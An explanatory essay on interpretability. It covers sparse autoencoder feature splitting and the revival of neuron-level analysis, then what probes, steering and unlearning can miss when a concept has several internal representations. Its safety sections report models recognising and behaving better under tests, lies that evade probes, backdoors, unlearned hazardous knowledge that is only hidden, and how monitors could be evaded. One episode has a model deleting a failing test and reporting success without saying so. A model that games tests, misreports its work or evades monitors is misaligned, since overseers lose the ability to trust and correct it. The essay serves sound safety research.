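
Larger lists have a different problem, caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes by six directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions, which has length √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with six features can rebuild it from "blue" and "square" at 1 each, for a penalty of 2*λ*. One with nine features can have a separate feature for each combination and rebuild the blue square from a single feature at 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the nine combinations give a lower loss and training favours them, even though the model uses only six directions.

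To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 autoencoders. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for rugby into sports, Ireland and words starting with R. These parts closely resembled the features of a smaller autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2.

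This is good evidence that a large autoencoder's features are not atomic, though the decompositions are rough. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, but the four wrong options were random features, which should be fairly easy to rule out. Writing the Einstein direction as a sum also doesn't show that GPT-2 ever uses the German part without the rest.

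Anthropic's earlier *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described the number of features as a "knob" for adjusting how much detail is visible. A shorter list of features is easier to understand but shows less detail. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They tested only two language models and no very large autoencoders, but nothing in their results suggests a size at which the list would stop changing.

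### The strong feature hypothesis

The example of coloured shapes comes from Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who argued in 2024 against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. Smith accepted that networks represent some concepts as directions. Under the strong hypothesis, a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If this is true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

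One objection is that there may be no fact about which concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and "greyhound" seems simple too. Adding more features to an autoencoder doesn't settle which concepts are simple, since with enough features it could have one for every piece of text it was trained on. Smith compares this to a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own unrelated name, and so loses what makes numbers useful.

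Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't represent anything in the program's input or output. Researchers who look only at which texts activate a feature would probably find such a counter meaningless. They might also miss that a feature's role can depend on which circuit uses it.

Smith's deepest objection is that a system can know something without any part of it standing for what it knows. We might expect a chess program to represent the board. But if it also had to explicitly represent how knights move, it would need something to apply that rule, which would need rules of its own. To avoid an endless regress, some part of the program must simply act correctly. Its knowledge of how knights move could consist of many circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal moves.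 The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

This argument shows that a catalogue of features can't fully explain any network. It leaves open how much of a real language model's knowledge is tacit, which is an empirical question. But where knowledge is tacit, it has no one correct unit, because no single state represents it.

### When a list of concepts has only one answer

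Mathematicians have known for decades that some problems of this kind have a unique solution. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a general way to identify them. They treat the concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations, and ask what else could have generated the same activations.

Suppose two hidden concepts vary independently and by the same amount, and the activations are weighted sums of them. If both concepts follow a bell curve, a scatter plot of one against the other is a round cloud. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so we can't tell from the data which axes are the original ones. If every value between two limits is equally likely, the cloud is a square. Rotating it 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other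 to be near zero. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, though their order and signs remain undetermined.

Squires and Ravikumar's theorem generalises this reasoning. Assumptions about how the concepts vary rule out some alternative descriptions, and assumptions about how they produce activations rule out others. If the remaining alternatives differ only in harmless ways, such as the names of the concepts, the description is unique.

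They use the theorem to recover a classic result about sparse features. Suppose each activation vector is a weighted sum of at most *s* concept directions from a list of *d*. If every set of 2*s* directions is linearly independent, the list is unique, except for the names and scales of the concepts. This is partly because two different combinations of at most *s* concepts can't give the same activations. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*s* directions that equals zero, which linear independence rules out.

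The directions themselves can be found geometrically. If only one concept is active at a time, every activation vector lies on one of *d* lines, and anyone with enough data will find the same lines. If two are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes. The plane for "brown" and "dog" crosses the plane for "wet" and "dog" along a line, which is the direction for "dog".

If every dog in the data is brown, however, no other plane crosses the first one, so nothing marks out the dog direction within it. The theorem avoids this by assuming that every combination of up to *s* concepts occurs, in varying strengths. Real concepts don't combine this freely. For example, texts don't mix French, a scoreless draw and a bread recipe in all possible proportions. The theorem also compares only lists of the same length, so it doesn't settle whether coloured shapes need six features or nine.

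Ordinary autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the directions either, although Squires and Ravikumar describe checks researchers can make after training. The GPT-2 autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained had about 43 active features on average, so at least every set of 86 directions would have to be independent. A theorem about perfect reconstructions also doesn't directly cover an autoencoder that leaves some error. Even if all these conditions held, the result would still rest on the assumption that activations are weighted sums of a fixed list of concepts, which is much of what Smith doubts.

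### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features. They used the output of an MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons, instead of the neurons' own activations. The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, so only the activations have special axes.

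The team compared the kinds of unit on a grammatical task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verbs such as "does" and "do" after phrases like "the athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they picked the units that seemed to matter most, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They then repeated the measurement with the chosen units removed and the others left intact. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better method for picking neurons, about 200 were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests, roughly matching learned features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because their activations are the network's own values.

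Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

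Superposition also predicts that later neurons should use the combinations of neurons in which a network stores its extra concepts. The best-known example was a feature for cars that appeared to be spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find it in 2019, now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

For language models, the evidence comes from Cammarata's work on the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign, or "pole", can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, but doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs appear to have started with one and gradually extended it. For example, a neuron that detected the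 letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

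They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a vague description such as "American places" could score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Simulating the neuron's strong activations word by word is harder. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

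Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to change a fact, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A middle position is possible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons add their results to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Most pairs of their output directions can be nearly at right angles, but at most 4,096 directions can be exactly at right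 angles to one another.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues also reported that their model could do without most of its neurons at any given moment. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9 per cent.

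A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need when their loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

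| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied also depends on how one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has one that is always on, which their experiment left untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent for the same loss.

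The router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If one expert receives mostly numbers, each of its neurons will seem to respond only to numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. In the Qwen model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so this criticism may not apply there.

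These counts show that readable parts don't guarantee a short explanation. They don't show that the neurons have several meanings, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a single clear function. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they asked one narrow question, whether the verb should be singular or plural, and held everything else at its average. An explanation of everything the model does with one token would be far longer.

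### What counts as one job

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", so the neuron has one function if we describe it by its output, but two unrelated functions if we describe it by what activates it.

Neither description is wrong, and a neuron's score depends on which one we choose. Cammarata gives a similar case, a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the team's tool missed this because it analyzed only earlier words. The neuron also activated weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and including these activations makes its job look broader and less tidy. Cammarata doesn't rely much on a single score.

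If we could redescribe jobs however we liked, the claim would be empty, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between any two texts. We can check a description by testing its predictions. The neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative, so the description "makes the model write 'John'" implies that a strongly negative activation will have this effect even in a text about neither passwords nor the Bible. A description that only lists those two topics implies nothing about texts on other topics.

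The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters asks how well the neuron descriptions would hold up on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. We most need explanations for these inputs, because it is hard to guess from the prompt what the model will do. A neuron might do one thing on ordinary text and another on text the researchers never tried. Features learned by an autoencoder have the same weakness, since they also depend on the texts it was trained on.

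### Unique units or a convenient set?

Readable neurons would solve the problem that Paulo and Belrose found. Two researchers who open the same model find the same neurons, whatever their random seeds, and they don't have to choose how many to look for. In that sense the list of neurons is unique, but the items on a unique list aren't always the right units for explanation. A company's payroll is a unique list of its employees. To explain a late delivery we might need to know about one driver, but to explain a merger we would probably talk about the board.

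It isn't clear that neurons are the smallest units of a network. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, and Tigges and colleagues divide its activity into modes. One of their neurons has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Listing a network's neurons, poles or modes would therefore give three lists of different lengths. Facts usually depend on many neurons, so a group of neurons may be a better unit for them than any single neuron.

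MLP neurons are also an incomplete set of units. They leave out the attention blocks and don't settle how to divide up the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects superposition.

Most neurons differ from one model to the next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a 2024 study, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the models. Changing the seed also changes the list of features learned from a single model. Size has a similar effect. Cammarata's larger image networks divided a general car neuron into neurons for particular kinds of car, much as a larger autoencoder divides a broad feature. Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder, whereas the number of neurons is a fact about the network they are studying, though not about the cars its neurons represent.

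The comparison by Arora and colleagues also counts against there being one right set of units. Neurons and learned features gave circuits of about the same size that explained the model's grammar about equally well, so this test doesn't single out either one as right. It does rule out the axes of the MLP outputs, which needed circuits about 100 times larger.

Neurons would have a stronger claim to be the right units if explanations based on them correctly predicted experimental results that explanations based on learned features got wrong. So far, practical comparisons seem to show only which units are more convenient for a given task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained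 on labelled examples.

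## What can safety checks miss if a concept has more than one representation?

A safety team can work with whatever units are convenient, provided they cover every way the model might do what the team is worried about. How much the team has to cover depends on its task, which might be to detect a concept while the model is using it, remove knowledge from the model, or certify that something dangerous isn't there.

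### A probe that scores 95 per cent

Suppose a model has two representations of the idea of breaking into a computer, one it uses in conversation and another it uses when writing code. Developers train a probe on conversations, and it catches 95 per cent of the cases where the model uses the first representation. If the model uses the first representation in 80 per cent of all cases, and the probe misses all the others, the probe catches 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of the total.

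If the developers' test examples are also conversations, the probe will catch 95 per cent of the cases in the test. Collecting more conversations would only make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. The true figure also depends on how people use the model. If half the cases came from code, the probe would catch 47.5 per cent of all cases, even with the same model and probe.

The developers can apply their test result to every situation only if the model has a single internal copy of the concept. If Kumar and colleagues are right that networks often hold a concept in disconnected pieces, this assumption will often be false. To reuse the probe on another model, the developers also need both models to share a representation, which similar behaviour doesn't guarantee.

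### Standards for a belief

Developers especially want to read a model's beliefs so they can catch it asserting something it believes is false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state mostly matches the truth.
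2. Coherence: the readings fit together logically, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false.
3. Uniformity: the same method reads the state in every domain, whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to output. For example, researchers might change the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence of use.

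Accuracy and coherence aren't enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because a probe that tracks another property can pass the same tests. In a list of statements about settled facts, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, so a probe could have learned either property. Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

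Uniformity matters because a belief probe is most valuable where nobody can check the answer. Developers have to train it on facts they can check, such as capital cities, and then trust it on questions such as whether the model believes its own code is safe. This works only if the model represents truth in the same way in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity makes sense if we are looking for "a single, unified belief-representation". They would say that a direction that flips with the subject matter must be read by a different method, so for simple probes, uniformity requires a single internal copy.

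They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because we would struggle to find and use a representation that lacked it. They don't claim that a model needs it to have beliefs, and a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would still believe things in some sense. Better theory could make uniformity easier to achieve. For example, probes seem to work best at later layers for logically complex sentences, so a rule that predicted the right layer for each sentence might let one method work everywhere. Having several representations of a concept is much less of a problem if we can predict which one the model will use.

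### Do truth probes carry over to new domains?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a truth probe on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Most probes transferred badly, although those trained on fact-recall datasets worked on one another's data. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper presents as evidence against a universal direction for truth.

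Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that cosine similarity can be misleading here, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, the second hardly affects either probe's output. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a similarity of (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. In their experiments, this weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 per cent.

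Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. It did equally badly when the prompt had asked for falsehoods, so that a true statement counted as the dishonest one.

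A probe trained on all these datasets together did well on all of them, so the model has at least one direction that separates truth from falsehood in every domain tested, though training on a single domain doesn't find it. After removing the general directions, the team still found other directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

Whether the model uses the general direction is less clear. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly weakened it. The general direction may just be a sum of specific ones. Suppose a model represents factual errors on one axis, sycophantic lies on a second and another kind of lie on a third. A probe that gives these axes the weights (1, 1, 0) would catch the first two kinds, even though the model has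 no common representation of them, but would miss the third. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

How well a probe works can also depend on the model's stage of training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B model before it was trained to be an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Developers who validate a probe before this training may have to validate it again afterwards.

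### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

A model that says "I do not know the answer" may be telling the truth or hiding what it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though it has been shown to know them. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. A similar probe at the model's middle layer was good at ranking the lies above the honest answers, but no lie scored high enough to reach the benchmark's alarm threshold.

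Even a good score on this dataset can mean little. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that had exactly the same words. They had also built directions by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. On Llama, these directions did no better than random ones at telling the identically worded lies and honest replies apart.

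Another direction did better. The team gave each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, wrote the same denial after every question, and subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other. This direction clearly distinguished lies from honest denials with the same wording on two of the four models, barely worked on a third, and failed on the fourth. Detection is still unreliable, though. With cutoffs that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, none of the six detectors the team tested caught half of the lies on any model.

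A probe may fail to transfer because it learned the wording of denials rather than a representation of lying, so the failure doesn't prove that a model has several representations of lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with probes trained only where a model answers truthfully. In those cases, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could be tracking either. However, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding that different types of deception can have different representations, although some overlap heavily.

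Successful transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie probe that transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in a small model. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than the lies.

### Suppressing the idea of being tested

Developers also use internal representations to change what a model does. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company describes the experiment in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety.

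The researchers found three directions by comparing activations on pairs of prompts. For the first, one prompt in each pair described an agent that realises it is being tested, and the other described an agent that doesn't. The other two directions concerned being monitored and behaving differently when observed. They then steered the model away from these directions during automated safety tests. Steering reduced how often its output mentioned being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. As a control, the researchers steered with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

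The rise in misbehaviour is evidence that the model uses at least one of these directions, but it doesn't measure how the model would behave if it didn't know it was being tested. Suppose a model recognises every test, and would misbehave 2 per cent of the time when it recognises one and 10 per cent when it doesn't. If suppression works in only half of the tests, the model will misbehave in 6 per cent of them. Researchers who assumed that suppression always worked would conclude that the model misbehaves 6 per cent of the time outside tests, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

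There are several reasons to think suppression was incomplete. The researchers set its strength to a tenth of the typical size of an activation vector, because stronger steering began to produce garbled or unusual output. The model could also have recognised tests through another representation that they didn't suppress. Fewer mentions of being tested don't rule this out, because the model often recognised tests without saying so. A probe for this awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with a second method, which translates activations into text. Either one method is unreliable or they detect partly different things. Anthropic reports that its later model, Mythos 5, also recognises tests at a significant rate and doesn't always say so.

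A direction that helps detect a behaviour may be useless for controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues experimented on 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They built a steering direction from a published method for detecting such models, but it was no better than random directions at switching the behaviour off.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

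Removing knowledge is harder than detecting it, because researchers have to disable every copy and every route to it. If they rely on a single explanation of where the model keeps the knowledge, that explanation has to include them all. In the network that computes XOR twice, for example, disabling either half alone leaves the behaviour intact.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, argues that the natural standard is a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. Many methods instead make the right answer less likely, replace it with another, or teach the model to refuse.

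In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models chose between options A to D, some were right only about 25 per cent of the time, as if they were guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

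The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some made text about cybersecurity disrupt the model's computation. With two of these methods, such text shifted the activations in a common direction. When the researchers removed only this shift, the right answer ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. Other methods seemed to let the model compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the right answers back to first place.

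In these models, unlearning seems to have left the original knowledge in place and blocked its use, so the knowledge didn't need a spare copy to survive. Other cases involve a second route to the knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested unlearning in a model that handles both pictures and text. After one method, the model's score for recognising in pictures the things it was meant to forget fell to 2.48, but its score for answering written questions about them was still 83.91. In their companion study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths, so blocking one path may leave others open.

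Better tests can expose some of this hidden knowledge. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that seemed to have forgotten something on standard tests looked different when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. 新智元 also describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. They then asked about other facts that nobody could deduce from the first set, and accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level. The retraining hadn't supplied those facts, so the models must have kept most of them. Researchers can use this test without knowing where a model keeps its knowledge.

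Unlearning methods also differ in how much they leave behind. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that a probe could recover less of the forgotten text from a model's hidden states after PINT, the paper's proposed method, than after any other method it compared. This is progress, but the result covers only what that probe could recover.

### Certifying that something is absent

To certify that a concept is absent from a model, inspectors need to know every form it could take inside the model. They therefore need something close to one correct explanation, since another valid explanation could include a part of the model they never checked.

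Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is planning something harmful, and their probe gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If the probe misses 5 per cent of harmful plans, as the developers' test suggests, then the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a harmful plan to about 0.6 per cent. If it really misses 24 per cent, the chance is about 2.6 per cent, more than four times as high. Repeating the check in the same situation may not help, because the model may consistently use the copy that the probe can't read.

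One episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a safety check could wrongly pass a model if its list of features is incomplete. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10 per cent of the tokens, the method that translates activations into text indicated that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, although the model never said so. Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature specifically for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its autoencoders may have been too small to learn one. An inspector who had only the autoencoder features might have concluded that the model wasn't thinking about grading.

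Certifying that a model lacks some knowledge is also difficult because, as *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) points out, there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows. We could be sure that a model was ignorant of a subject if its developers had trained it from scratch without any mention of the subject, but this is usually too expensive. The paper instead compares questions about Harry Potter, which most models know well, with questions about authors invented for a benchmark.

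For each question, Peleg and colleagues subtracted a model's activations for an anonymised version from its activations for the original. These differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. The amount of scatter distinguished Harry Potter from the invented authors in all ten models tested, but it was a weaker guide to whether unlearning had worked. More scatter was associated with less success at recovering knowledge by putting examples in the prompt, but the correlation was only about −0.5, and the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. A low risk of recovery by one method therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

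### When several copies help

Several copies of a concept also give a monitor several places to look. If a model uses two copies at the same time, a monitor has to detect only one of them, whereas someone trying to remove the concept has to remove both. Suppose each copy has its own probe, which catches 80 per cent of cases. If the probes' misses are independent, they both miss the same case only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96 per cent of cases.

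A second probe also helps when the model uses the copies in different situations. In the example of conversations and code, adding a probe that caught 95 per cent of the cases involving code would raise the overall detection rate from 76 to 95 per cent. However, two probes produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, together they could flag up to 2 per cent.

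The two methods can also work in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used translations of activations into text to find unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and confirmed the findings with independent methods. In Mythos Preview, the probe and the translations agreed only weakly overall, but Anthropic was more confident about the transcripts that both flagged.

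A monitor can be useful even if it misses many cases, which is one reason Lindsey's team is working on monitors without waiting for a complete account of how models work. If a model makes five harmful attempts and the probe has an independent 24 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance of it missing all five is less than 0.1 per cent. But the misses in our example aren't independent, because the probe will miss all five attempts if the model makes them while writing code. Overall, if the five attempts always come from a single kind of situation, the chance of catching at least one is only about 80 per cent.

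Training a model to avoid setting off the probe could make this worse, because it would discourage the model from using the copy that the probe can read, but not the other one. If the model's use of the first copy fell from 80 to 40 per cent of cases, the probe would catch only 38 per cent of all cases, but it could still catch 95 per cent in a test limited to cases that used that copy.

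## What should interpretability research aim for under each answer?

A developer whose probe misses some harmful cases can build a second probe, or can try to understand the whole model so well that nothing in it stays hidden. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from the goal of complete understanding in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later. Their reasons were mostly practical, but the choice also depends on whether a model has a unique explanation. If it has thousands, looking for the one true explanation makes little sense.

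### Extracting the explanation inside the network

The most ambitious aim is to take a network apart into its true components and recover an explanation that it already contains. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this aim with an argument about compression. An equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. We understand the pendulum because the equation captures a regularity. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

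A network that handles new inputs correctly must have learned regularities from its training data, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard its internal computations as an implicit explanation of its answers. They call the ideal statement of these computations the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. Their aim therefore assumes uniqueness in the fourth sense, that there is one correct explanation.

The measure of success is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation sets out a series of steps and is faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. Matching the network's outputs isn't enough, because a table of sums gives the same answers as a network that computes them by adding angles, but nothing in the table corresponds to the angles.

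This test can pick out one explanation only after researchers decide which maps to allow between an explanation and the network's internal values. An explanation might use the variable "at least one input is 1", which is either true or false, while the neuron in question holds a number such as 2. Comparing them requires a map from one to the other. Sutter's team proved that with no limits on the map, any algorithm for the task will fit. If researchers allow no map at all, the explanation has to produce the network's own numbers, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the weights, which explains nothing.

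The aim also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. The principle is independent of uniqueness, since a network might have only one correct explanation that nobody could follow, or several that a student could follow. It also doesn't cover everything a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, either of which could lead to a dangerous action.

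Some evidence is encouraging. Researchers have understood small networks that add numbers, and Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading one neuron's description every second would take 79 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the neurons interact. Introducing an interview with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

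### Tools for particular problems

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative in which researchers start from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, which the paper calls a North Star. They then find a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem that they can work on with today's models. They try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and invent new ones only when those fail.

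The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in safety tests before its release, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of the model to discover that the first result was misleading. But they may not have fully suppressed the recognition, as with Mythos Preview, so 8 per cent isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use.

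DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on autoencoders but didn't abandon it.

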